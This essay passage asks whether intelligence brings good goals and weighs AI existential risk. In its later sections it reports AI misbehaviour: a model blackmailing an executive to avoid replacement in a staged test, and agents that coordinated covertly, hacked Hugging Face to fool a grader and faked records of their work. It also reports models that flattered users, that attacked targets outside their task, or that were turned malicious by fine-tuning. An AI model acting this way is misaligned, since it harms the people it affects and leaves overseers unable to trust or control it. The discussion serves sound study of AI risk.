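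The political scientist Majid Rafizadeh gave a popular version of the hopeful view in a 2026 newspaper column. He writes that the most intelligent people he meets are among the kindest, and wonders whether a far greater intelligence would see cruelty and domination as self-defeating. He says he isn't using the usual definition of intelligence. If his definition includes kindness, then a more intelligent machine would be kinder, but nobody knows whether the machines companies are building will be intelligent in that sense. Domination is also self-defeating mainly among rough equals, who can retaliate.

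Aaronson accepts that a superintelligence could care only about paperclips, but denies that this would happen easily. He argues that education has improved people's goals as well as their means of reaching them, by widening their sympathies and helping to end slavery. He says a paperclip machine would have to master human moral philosophy to deceive people better, yet never use it to question its own instructions. He therefore rejects orthogonality in practice and proposes a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis" instead, which holds that intelligence and good goals point in different directions, but are less than a right angle apart.

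By 2025 Aaronson was less sure. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post about the book of that name by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, he says he doesn't know whether an AI's goals are orthogonal to its abilities in the sense that matters. But he had come to think that governments should be more cautious about AI, which is a sensible response to that uncertainty.

### Müller and Cannon on two kinds of intelligence

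Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept both premises of the usual argument that AI poses an existential risk, but deny that the conclusion follows, because they think the premises rely on different senses of "intelligence". The first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and that people could not control it. In their view, this is true only of general intelligence, meaning a greater degree of the intelligence humans have. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, which they think is true only of instrumental intelligence, the ability to find the means to a given goal without ever questioning the goal.

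They argue that no single meaning of intelligence makes both premises true. A general intelligence could reflect on its goals, as a person raised to count grains of sand might one day ask whether it was worth doing. A purely instrumental intelligence, such as a champion chess program, has no information about the world beyond the board, so it poses no threat.

The chess argument is the weaker half. A chess program is harmless mainly because its skill is narrow, not because it cannot question its goal. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence also covers only the ability to achieve goals, but in every environment a computer could simulate. A system that scored very highly on it could presumably plan around people's attempts to stop it, even if it never reflected on its aims.

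A better objection is that intelligent minds can reflect on their goals, but reflection requires some standard to judge a goal by. People revise their goals largely because they have many that conflict. The sand counter gives up because he is bored or lonely, or because his children want to see him. A mind with a single goal would judge any proposed change to that goal by the goal itself and would normally reject the change, which is why Bostrom expects final goals to be stable. This reply is weaker for language models, which may have absorbed something close to the full range of conflicting human concerns from their training text. Reflection might improve such a system's goals, or change them in ways nobody intended.

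### Clever people

In 1945 Gustave Gilbert, an American psychologist at the Nuremberg prison, gave IQ tests to 21 of the Nazi leaders awaiting trial. Their scores averaged 128, a level that about 3% of the general population would reach. Arthur Seyss-Inquart, who had ruled the occupied Netherlands, scored 141, and Hermann Göring scored 138. The propagandist Julius Streicher had the lowest score, 106.

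The scores show that highly intelligent people can take part in atrocities. They can't settle whether intelligence makes a difference, because the leading ministers of almost any government would probably do well on such a test. A fair comparison would need the scores of equally prominent Germans who refused to serve the regime.

In response to the objection that some Nazis were clever, Aaronson says that those with doctorates were mostly mediocre. He calls the Second World War a "civilization-scale test of the Orthogonality Thesis" and says the more moral side won partly because it attracted better minds. But the war was a poor test. Many of the scientists who worked for the Allies had little choice of side, because the Nazis had persecuted them or their families as Jews and they had fled. The winners also included Stalin's Soviet Union. And Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, who led the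 campaign against "Jewish physics", had both won Nobel prizes.

Larger studies do link intelligence to staying out of trouble. Terrie Moffitt and colleagues (1981) reported a correlation of −0.19 between IQ and the number of juvenile offences in a large Danish sample (−0.17 after adjusting for social class). A correlation is the cosine of the angle between two sets of scores, each measured from its average, so we can put a number on Aaronson's joke. A correlation of 0.19 between intelligence and obeying the law gives an angle of about 79 degrees, a little less than a right angle. Differences in IQ account for under 4% of the variation in offences.

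Part of even this small link comes from people's families. Thomas Frisell and colleagues (2012) followed about 700,000 Swedish men and found that those who scored lower on intelligence tests at conscription were more likely to be convicted of a violent crime. The association was about half as strong when they compared full brothers. Clever offenders may also be harder to catch, and people with good job prospects have more to lose from prison. A lower crime rate among more intelligent people is therefore weak evidence that they have kinder motives.

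Studies that look more directly at motives find very little connection with intelligence. Ernest O'Boyle and colleagues (2013) combined 48 samples and found no consistent relation between intelligence and narcissism, psychopathy or Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others). Armin Falk and colleagues (2018) surveyed about 80,000 people in 76 countries. Those who rated their own maths ability higher were slightly more altruistic (by a few hundredths of a standard deviation for each point on an eleven-point scale) and also slightly more willing to take revenge.

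Aaronson could fairly object that he was talking about education and whole societies, where the effects may be larger than they are between individuals. But human beings all start with much the same emotions, need one another's company and live under laws that can punish them. An AI system need not share any of that, so even if the correlation among people had been strong, it might not have held for AI.

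### Knowing what people value

Researchers can measure the relation directly in AI systems. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) scored 26 chat models on general capability, based on what their results on a dozen standard tests had in common. It then compared the models' ranking on that score with their rankings on various safety tests. The table gives some of the correlations, with the Danish figure for comparison. A positive correlation means that more capable models (or people) behaved better, and the last column converts each correlation to an angle.

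| What the test measures | Correlation with ability | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 | 35° |
| Rejecting common false beliefs | 0.81 | 36° |
| Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.33 | 71° |
| People: committing fewer juvenile offences | 0.19 | 79° |
| Avoiding stereotypes when a question is ambiguous | −0.37 | 112° |
| Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text adventure games | −0.50 | 120° |
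| Not just repeating the answer a user prefers | −0.67 | 132° |

More capable models showed much more knowledge of ethics, but they behaved no better on average and were considerably more likely to flatter. Flattery probably got worse because people tend to reward answers that agree with them, and more capable models learn this more thoroughly. Ren and colleagues warn against relying on the distinction between moral knowledge and moral conduct without measuring each case. These models are long out of date, and developers have since worked to reduce flattery. But if that work was needed, greater capability alone was not solving the problem.

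People show a milder version of the same gap. Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust (2014) surveyed American professors and found that 60% of those who specialised in ethics thought it wrong to eat the meat of mammals regularly, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. But 37% of the ethicists said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 45% of the professors outside philosophy, and the researchers could not rule out that this difference was due to chance.

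A programming mistake at OpenAI shows how a model can learn what people value and be trained to act against it. Daniel Ziegler and colleagues (2019) were training an early language model, GPT-2, to write text that human raters liked. One night a bug reversed the sign of the reward. The model still wrote fluently, but its text became sexually explicit, because the raters had been told to give such text very low marks. The training signal contained the same information about human preferences, but it now rewarded the model for writing what people would hate. A model has to represent human values to predict what people write or to please them, but that representation can serve any aim that training produces.

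A small amount of further training can change that aim. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, such as recommending that AI should enslave humans. This did not happen when the training examples said that the user wanted insecure code for a class.

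The experiment supports Aaronson in one respect. The model seems to have linked different kinds of bad conduct, with sabotage and contempt for people appearing together as they might in a human villain, so its goals were not simply random. But he also thinks that someone normally has to make an effort to separate intelligence from good goals. Here 6,000 examples were enough to do that, and they left most of the model's ability intact.

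### Wrong aims or no steady aims

All this assumes that a capable system will have fairly steady aims of some kind. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, suggest that it may not, and that advanced systems will more often fail erratically than pursue the wrong goal. They gave models the same task at least 30 times and split the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

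Bias is the consistent part of the error, and variance measures how much the answers scatter. Suppose the right answer is 0. A system that always answers 10 has a squared error of 100, all from bias. One that answers 10 half the time and −10 the other half has the same squared error, all from variance. The researchers call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first system and 1 for the second.

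The models Hägele and colleagues tested, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, became more incoherent the longer they reasoned or acted. Even among repeated attempts at the same question, longer attempts were less consistent than shorter ones, though about as accurate. Model size had a less clear effect. Larger models in the Qwen3 family were more consistent on easy questions but, if anything, slightly less consistent on the hardest. The researchers conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

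That would partly support premise 3 and partly weaken it. An erratic machine is less likely to plot against people, but it is also poorly suited to running a vaccine programme. Averaging many answers makes the results much more consistent, but a machine that acts in the world can rarely undo an action and try again.

The conclusion goes well beyond the experiments. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critical post from February 2026, points out that by the paper's measure, a model with a few tiny errors would count as highly incoherent if they were scattered, while a rock would count as perfectly coherent. The post also says that larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones in most of the experiments. One of the paper's researchers replied that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of their writing had overstated what the results imply for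 superintelligence.

A more basic limit is that the main tests had known right answers, and the researchers believe the models' training goals matched those answers well. They expect the opposite pattern when the training goal is slightly wrong. As systems improve, their errors should become less scattered and they should learn the training goal better, so most of the remaining error would come from the goal being wrong. The stronger orthogonality thesis is about this kind of near miss. A system that concealed its goals and answered every question correctly would also show no error on these tests.

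Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and found that the choices of larger models fitted a single scale of values more closely. GPT-4o's choices placed different values on human lives in different countries, which OpenAI surely did not intend. Stated choices may depend on how the researchers worded the questions, and they are weak evidence of what a model would do with real power.

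## How intelligence creates dangers as well as cures

If a superintelligence has no troublesome goals of its own and does what its users ask, Premise 3 depends on what they would ask for. Much scientific knowledge is dual-use, meaning that it can be used for harm as well as good. For example, a better understanding of viruses helps people make vaccines, but it also helps anyone who wants to make a weapon.

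### Cleverer people who are no kinder

In 2008 the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that it would be dangerous to make people more intelligent without also making them morally better. They had in mind drugs and genetic changes that might improve memory or learning, but the argument applies to any cheap source of intelligence. The bioethicist John Harris quotes its five steps in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010) before arguing against them. The steps are roughly as follows.

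1. Doing great harm is much easier than doing an equal amount of good.
2. As science advances, smaller and smaller groups become able to harm millions of people, and greater intelligence speeds up science.
3. Among billions of people, a few will want to do such harm unless nearly everyone becomes morally better.
4. Nobody knows how to bring about that much moral improvement soon.
5. So scientific progress is in one respect for the worse, and extra intelligence adds to the danger until moral improvement catches up.

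A simple calculation illustrates the third step. Suppose one person in a hundred million would kill everybody if they could. The chance that at least one person with the means would do so is 1 in 100,000 if a thousand people, chosen at random, have the means, and 63% if a hundred million do.

By the same arithmetic, if moral improvement cut the number of would-be destroyers by nine tenths, the 63% would fall to about 10%. That reduction would be well worth having even if, as Harris complains, moral improvement could never eliminate malevolence.

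### Whether harm is easier than good

Harris finds the first step absurd. In December 2009, a passenger named Jasper Schuringa overpowered a man trying to blow up an airliner with 290 people on board, probably saving them all within minutes. Vaccines save far more people, and a nurse can give 32 children a dose of polio vaccine about as fast as a gunman can kill 32 students.

Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, reply that Schuringa could save so many lives only because somebody else was about to take them. Most drivers could plough into a crowd on any day, but few people ever get the chance to save that many lives at once. They compare a life to a house of cards, which falls if one card is removed. The campaign that eradicated smallpox took ten years and had to reach every country, including the worst-governed, while anyone who wanted to bring the disease back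 would need to succeed in only one place.

They make the stronger case here, though one of their arguments fails. They say that a killer takes away the victim's whole future, while a rescuer deserves credit for only part of the future he saves, because that future also depends on countless other things. But they define benefiting someone as making her better off than she would otherwise have been. By that definition, a lifeguard who saves a drowning child gives her all the years she goes on to live.

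Harris's smallpox example still matters, because the disease killed at least 300 million people in the twentieth century, about three times as many as the century's wars. Persson and Savulescu's first step compares one harmful act with one helpful act, but the totals also depend on how many people attempt each, and far more people work in medicine than attempt mass murder. That is little comfort if a single act could cause what Persson and Savulescu call "Ultimate Harm", which makes worthwhile life on earth impossible for ever. Nobody can do an equal amount of good, because no single act can guarantee that life will continue.

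### What it costs to hold back

Harris's main objection is that while people wait for a method of moral improvement that may never come, others will die of causes that faster science could have prevented. He adds that much of the danger comes from incompetence, which better morals would not cure. The astronomer Martin Rees warned that an interconnected world will include some foolish people, and that even one could cause a disaster.

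Persson and Savulescu say that Harris misread them. They claimed that progress made things worse in one respect, not overall, and they want scientists to pursue both kinds of enhancement at once. But in a later paper they speculated that technological progress has been bad on the whole since it first gave people the means to cause Ultimate Harm, and will remain so until people can handle those means responsibly. This is fairly close to the view Harris attributed to them.

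Elizabeth Fenton, in *The perils of failing to enhance*, points out that any drug that makes people kinder will come from scientific research, so slowing science would also delay the drug. Gordon and Ragonese develop the same worry in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*. Fenton also objects to the 2008 paper's comparison of scientific progress to a lottery with a 1% chance of losing everything and a 2% chance of a small prize. She argues that the prize looks small only to people who are already healthy and comfortable. Persson and Savulescu answered that even a slight risk of a major catastrophe deserves special weight.

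Fenton is right that sick and poor people have much more to gain, but many of them lack money and clinics rather than discoveries. Her other example, climate change, is less convincing now than when she wrote. She said we would almost certainly not find a solution without enhanced minds, but researchers and manufacturers have since made solar power cheap without them.

Harris hopes that better thinking will also improve people's morals, since prejudice often rests on false beliefs. *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (2014) also questions whether anyone can cleanly separate cognitive from moral enhancement. Persson and Savulescu accept that education reduces racism, but reply that people often fail to do what they know is right. The behavior of the ethicists who condemned eating meat and then ate it for dinner supports this point.

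### Whether intelligence endangers the species that has it

In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, David Klotz (2026) makes a broader argument that does not depend on malicious people. He suggests that general intelligence may be the only biological strategy that creates threats to the survival of the species using it. Humans took about 290,000 years to develop agriculture and only another 10,000 to develop nuclear weapons, while horseshoe crabs have lasted 450 million years without endangering themselves. Klotz thinks intelligence creates existential risks faster than it creates defences. He expects even a well-aligned AI, one that pursues what people intend, to have the same problem, because its power to change the world would exceed its ability to predict the results.

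In a 1995 debate, the astronomer Carl Sagan remarked that it is better to be smart than stupid, other things being equal. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr replied that bacteria, fungi and plants had managed well without being smart. Late in life, Mayr concluded that high intelligence may be a lethal mutation, according to Resilience's *Are we too smart for our own good?* (2025).

The comparison with horseshoe crabs is unfair to humans because it sets one species against a whole lineage, most of whose species have died out. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, so at 300,000 years ours is still within the normal span. Klotz concedes that looking only at survivors could mislead. He also cites evidence that larger-brained mammals are at greater risk of extinction, but this is because they breed slowly, which is hardly a problem for a population of eight billion.

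Life without intelligence can also wreck a planet. More than two billion years ago, cyanobacteria filled the air with oxygen, which was poisonous to much of the life around them and may have helped to freeze the earth. The cyanobacteria themselves survived, so this example doesn't fully refute Klotz.

The best evidence against Klotz's pessimism is that people live much longer than they used to. Average life expectancy worldwide was about 32 years in 1900 and is about 73 today. Much of the rise comes from fewer children dying, and a good deal of it from discoveries such as vaccines and antibiotics. However, Klotz is asking how long the species will last, and a species could live well for three centuries and then destroy itself.

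Nuclear weapons are his best case. In 1979 American warning computers showed a large Soviet attack because someone had loaded training data into the live system. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system registered sunlight on clouds as five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Nobody in either incident wanted a war, which supports Harris and Rees on the danger of incompetence.

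The 81 years since the last nuclear attack are only limited evidence that we are safe from nuclear war. If the chance of a nuclear war were 1% every year, the world would still have a 44% chance of avoiding one for 81 years, but only a 37% chance of avoiding one for a century. The record also does not show that humanity is close to extinction, because a nuclear war might leave many survivors.

Other cases fit Klotz's claim about speed less well. In the late 1920s chemists invented refrigerant gases that damage the ozone layer, and two other chemists recognised the danger in 1974. In 1987 governments agreed to limit the gases, and the layer is now recovering. In 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its orbit, a first step towards a defence that only an intelligent species could build. Danger did grow faster than defence with nuclear weapons, against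 which no country has a reliable shield, but these cases are too few to show that it generally does.

### Ord's estimates

The philosopher Toby Ord tried to put numbers on these dangers in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. For natural risks he has some evidence, because humans have survived for about 2,000 centuries. If the risk of extinction in each century is r, the chance of surviving that long is

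(1 − r)^2000.

If the risk of extinction had been 1% per century, humanity's chance of surviving this long would have been about one in 500 million. Ord says in AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) that "it couldn't really be 1 percent per century". With a risk of 1 in 10,000 per century, the chance of surviving would have been 82%. The inference is somewhat weakened because nobody would be here to do the calculation if we had died out, but the usual lifespan of mammal species suggests a similar risk.

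| Cause of an existential catastrophe | Ord's 2020 estimate for the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| Asteroids, volcanoes and exploding stars | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| AI that is not aligned | 1 in 10 |
| All causes, including some not listed here | 1 in 6 |

Toby Ord's estimates for new technologies are one careful author's judgement, with no comparable track record to support them. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that they are meant to show only "the right order of magnitude", and raises the concern that readers will anchor on them anyway. If they are even roughly right, human ingenuity has created far more existential risk than nature has. AI is the largest risk on his list, so anyone who uses the total to argue that the world needs a superintelligence to rescue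 it should first subtract AI's share.

In a later lecture, *The Precipice revisited*, Ord (2024) judged that the risk from climate change was falling, thanks to progress on emissions and better evidence against extreme warming. He thought the risk of nuclear war had risen since Russia invaded Ukraine. The news on pandemics was mixed, because Covid-19 had exposed weak institutions but had also sped up vaccine development.

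### Bostrom's urn

Bostrom describes a more general danger in his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey balls are inventions that do both good and harm, and a black ball is an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it. People have not drawn a black ball so far, but if they did, they could not uninvent it.

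His main example is an imaginary history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from cheap materials. In reality a bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Physicists did not choose this, and they could not have known before doing the research that bombs would be so hard to make. The hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, some set of inventions will eventually make devastation extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at policing individuals and at cooperation between states.

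Nobody knows whether Bostrom's urn of possible inventions contains a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. If it does, greater intelligence would probably lead us to draw it sooner, though it might also help us find protective inventions first. Bostrom's possible remedies include very intrusive surveillance and effective global government, both of which could help a tyrant. Rees also worries that safety might require giving up too much privacy and individuality.

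### What people have done with AI

The best direct test in biology was fairly reassuring. Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt laboratory tasks related to making viruses, using either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 others (6.6%). With so few people completing it, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but those differences could also have been due to chance.

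The trial used models from mid-2025, and today's are much stronger. It is also weak evidence about how AI might help people who already have laboratory training. In the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, scientists and a wish to kill on a large scale, but failed to make effective biological weapons. A group like that might gain more from expert advice from AI than a novice would.

The evidence on hacking is more worrying. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could solve before April 2025. In three of ten attempts, the model also took over a simulated company network, a 32-step task that the institute estimated would take a person about 20 hours. The network had no active defenders, so a well-protected company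 would be a harder target. In May the institute reported that models were improving at its cyber tasks faster than the earlier trend.

Criminals and states already misuse AI that is far short of superintelligence. In November 2025 Anthropic said that a group it believed had Chinese state backing had used Claude to do most of the work in attacks on about 30 organisations, a few of which succeeded. Outsiders cannot easily check Anthropic's account, but the group evidently found Claude useful. In other cases AI agents attacked computers without anyone telling them to, which is a failure of control rather than misuse.

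### Danger without superintelligence

In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021), John Sotos argues that narrower software already makes people dangerous enough. A mind can do harm only through the things it controls, such as weapons, laboratories or a secret police. Joseph Stalin did not have superhuman intelligence, but he controlled the Soviet state, which killed about a million people in 1937 and 1938. Sotos thinks governments should therefore concentrate on securing dangerous equipment and knowledge, whoever or whatever might misuse them.

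He supports this with a formula. If N people could each end civilisation, and each has a probability P of doing so in any year, the median time that civilisation survives is

ln(0.5) / (N · ln(1 − P)).

If 3,000 biologists are able to cause a catastrophe, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in any year, the median time until the first catastrophe is 231 years. It falls to 23 years if there are 30,000 such biologists. Adding a superintelligence exactly as dangerous as one more biologist to the original 3,000 would shorten the median by only 28 days.

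This all depends on the machine being no more dangerous than one person. Sotos also considers a murderous superintelligence with a 5% chance of ending civilisation each year, which he equates to adding 50,000 biologists. In the world with 3,000 biologists, that would cut the median survival time from 231 years to about 13. He argues that a world with 50,000 such biologists is more likely than a murderous machine and would come sooner. Both that comparison and his one-in-a-million figure are guesses. The formula also leaves out a more ordinary effect of AI, that a widely available system could increase N by teaching more people what the biologists know.

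Sotos mentions hurrying to build a benevolent superintelligence that would protect humanity from narrower software, but dismisses this as trying to build God and "the pinnacle of hubris". Even so, if present-day systems are already dangerous, waiting for superintelligence is not safe either.

### Defence

Harris's reply to the threat of engineered diseases is that better science might produce a vaccine in time. Defenders do gain from intelligence, and for software there is a reason to expect that they will eventually gain more than attackers. Imagine a program with 100 flaws that a hacker could exploit. Attackers find each flaw with probability x, and defenders independently find and fix it first with the same probability. That leaves attackers with

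100 · x · (1 − x)

usable flaws on average. If x is 10%, they have 9. If both sides improve to 50%, they have 25, but at 90% they are back to 9, and at 99% they have only about one. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe described this pattern in 2019. As both sides become more capable, attackers benefit at first and defenders later.

The model assumes that defenders search for flaws as hard as attackers do, that nobody adds new flaws, and that defenders fix every flaw they find. Fixing a flaw is harder than finding it. In a 2025 competition held by DARPA, the US defence research agency, AI systems found 86% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software and repaired 68%. Users then have to install the repair. Microsoft published a fix for the flaw used in the 2017 WannaCry attack two months before the attack, which still hit more than 200,000 computers and disrupted hospitals across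 England.

Human bodies are harder to repair than software. Even a vaccine designed in days, as Moderna's was, needs months of testing and production, while an attacker can release a virus without safety trials. The most promising defences against engineered pandemics may be those that work against unfamiliar diseases. Good masks and cleaner indoor air would slow many airborne infections, and testing sewage for unfamiliar genetic material could reveal an outbreak early. AI could make all of these cheaper or better. Governments could also start on them now, with existing knowledge, if they were willing to pay before an outbreak.

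## Whether people could keep control of a superintelligence

Misuse requires an AI system that does what its user asks, but a system might also stop doing what anybody asks. Loss of control means that AI systems act outside anyone's control and people cannot regain it. Premise 4, that the dangers of superintelligence would do less harm than waiting for it, depends heavily on how likely this is. Informed people's estimates range from practically zero to near certainty.

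### Carlsmith's six steps

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) breaks the worry about losing control of AI into steps that a reader can accept or reject separately. His argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best people at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand roughly what they would gain from power over people. They need not be superintelligent, since they could be mediocre at much else.

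He gave each step a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. The last column multiplies them as it goes.

| Step, by 2070 | Probability, given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
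| Some systems in use do seek power, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The systems would seek power because, as Bostrom argued, it helps with almost any goal. Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where the contamination is hard to clean up but doesn't work against the people cleaning it.

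He was most uncertain about the third step. Developers train a system by rewarding behaviour they can observe, so penalising lies may teach it only to avoid the lies that people catch. But training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and ordinary testing should reveal many of the problems. The fifth step is also far from certain. A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and a disaster on that scale would lead to recalls, new laws and perhaps international bans.

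Carlsmith is also cautious about the popular comparison that humans now control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are cleverer. Chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but never ruled them, and chimpanzees, unlike people developing AI, had no say in how their cleverer successors turned out.

He called his 5% estimate "highly-unstable". Low and high guesses for the steps gave a range of about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to over 10%, without saying in his note which steps he had changed. If someone now takes the first two steps as given because companies compete to build agents that plan, his original numbers for the other four multiply to 9.9%.

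Multiplying the probabilities of many steps can also mislead. People are reluctant to put any single step above 90%, and six steps at 90% come to only 53%, so a longer argument tends to look less likely whatever its merits. Carlsmith tried a version with three steps and again got about 5%, but he had picked the numbers to match his earlier result, so this is a weak check. His steps also leave out some routes to the same catastrophe.

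### The case for near certainty

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone will die. Soares heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. Their claim assumes that someone builds a superintelligence, whereas Carlsmith's 5% includes the chance that nobody builds even his less capable systems by 2070. In his terms, they treat the last four steps as close to certain.

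Yudkowsky and Soares base their argument on how developers make AI. They train a modern system by adjusting a vast collection of numbers until its outputs score well. Nobody writes the system's goals into it, and nobody can read them off the numbers. Goals that produce good behaviour during training may later lead to behaviour the developers didn't want. People, for example, evolved a taste for sugar because it supplied energy, then invented sweeteners that supply none. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to have similarly strange preferences, which it could satisfy better by using the world's resources than by keeping people alive. They think humanity would lose a conflict with it, even though they can't say how, much as a beginner can predict losing to a chess champion without predicting the moves.

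Engineers normally learn from failures. Yudkowsky and Soares's best point is that AI developers can test their safety methods only on systems too weak to kill everyone, and the methods then have to work the first time on a system that could. They compare this to a space probe that nobody can repair after launch.

The comparison with evolution is weaker, because developers can test a model, look inside it to some extent and retrain it, whereas nothing inspected what evolution produced. The gap between safe tests and real conditions would also be less worrying if each generation of models were only slightly more capable than the last, since most of what was true of one would be true of the next. Yudkowsky and Soares can fairly answer that models may suddenly become able to escape even if their abilities improve gradually. These arguments make a good case for serious danger, but they don't obviously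 justify near certainty, which would require confidence that no training method people try will work well enough.

### What AI agents have done

Until recently the evidence came mostly from staged experiments. In 2025 Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic put 16 models from several companies in charge of email at fictional firms. In one scenario, the emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. The researchers had deliberately left the model few other ways to avoid being replaced, so sceptics could dismiss the blackmail as the model continuing a fictional story in the way the plot suggested.

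In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what happened. Two of the investigators work at METR, which measures what AI agents can do, and the third is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies how to guard against untrustworthy AI. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking exercises, and meant each to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages. Within about five days they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 had joined the attack.

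The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool an automatic marker. Many had exercises that were impossible to solve in the intended way. They had found other ways to produce the right answers, but they believed the marker would also check their methods. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its version of the marker did not check methods, so the attack did not improve their scores.

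Three details are more troubling than the motive. The agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but over 90% of those active on the message board at the time joined in. Some gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the group. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained faked records of what an agent had done. The fakes seem to have been small trials meant to deceive the marker, not people, but the investigators could not rule out having missed subtler ones.

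Anthropic also disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. Reuters reported a fourth case in September. Later that month, the UK AI Security Institute published results for GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's most capable public model. The institute had tested an early version in a simulation, with OpenAI's filters against hacking switched off. The Next Web reported that the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI then shelved the October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters.

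### Bad tests or early signs

These incidents can be read as misconfigured tests of fallible tools. OpenAI had reduced its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and 93% of the exercises that the agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. OpenAI had also trained its models to work with other agents in some settings, and it believes the habit spread to settings where it was unwanted. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the safeguards on its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved fairly cautiously. Fortune also suggested that the AI didn't know it was hacking, but the agents' reasoning, which Wijk and colleagues published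 a month later, undermines that suggestion.

The other reading is that the agents did, clumsily, what Carlsmith and Bostrom had predicted. Nobody told them to collect passwords, computers and allies, but they did so because these are useful for almost any purpose, including a pointless one. OpenAI found that a training run that contributed to the main model had rewarded attempts to probe off-limits systems, and that these attempts had become more frequent during the run. It called the incident a "warning shot" and listed misaligned behaviour among the causes.

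Both readings are partly right. Poor isolation explains how the agents could get out, and impossible exercises explain some of their persistence. But neither fully explains why hundreds of agents did something they had identified as wrong.

The two explanations predict different things. If flaws in the tests were the main cause, incidents should become rare once companies isolate their systems properly and let agents give up on hopeless tasks, even as the models improve. If the behaviour comes from models being good at pursuing goals, stronger models should break the rules more often under the same safeguards, including on ordinary, solvable work, and should begin to hide it from people.

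The institute's figures look more like the second prediction, but the rise from 6.3% to 29.2% may partly reflect skill rather than willingness, because a stronger model completes more of the attacks it starts. GPT-6.1 Astra also fits the second prediction better, though OpenAI may have done much of the model's training before tightening its rules in August.

A year without warning signs from AI systems would be hard to interpret. Carlsmith expected warnings to become rarer as systems got better at predicting what people would catch, whether or not anyone had fixed the underlying problem. He also doubted that clear warnings would be enough. Greenhouse gas emissions are still rising, for example, although scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896.

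### Whether self-improvement would run away

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues against the idea of an intelligence explosion in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs strong evidence and that its proponents have offered little. Like the economist Charles Jones, he argues that ideas get harder to find and that weak links hold progress back. He also points out that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in tasks such as playing chess.

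The formula of Bloom and his colleagues, in which progress equals research effort divided by a power of the level of technology, shows what a runaway would take. Call the level of technology A. Suppose AI does the research, so that effort rises with technology as A^k. With their estimate of 3 for the power, the growth rate is proportional to

A^k / A³ = A^(k − 3).

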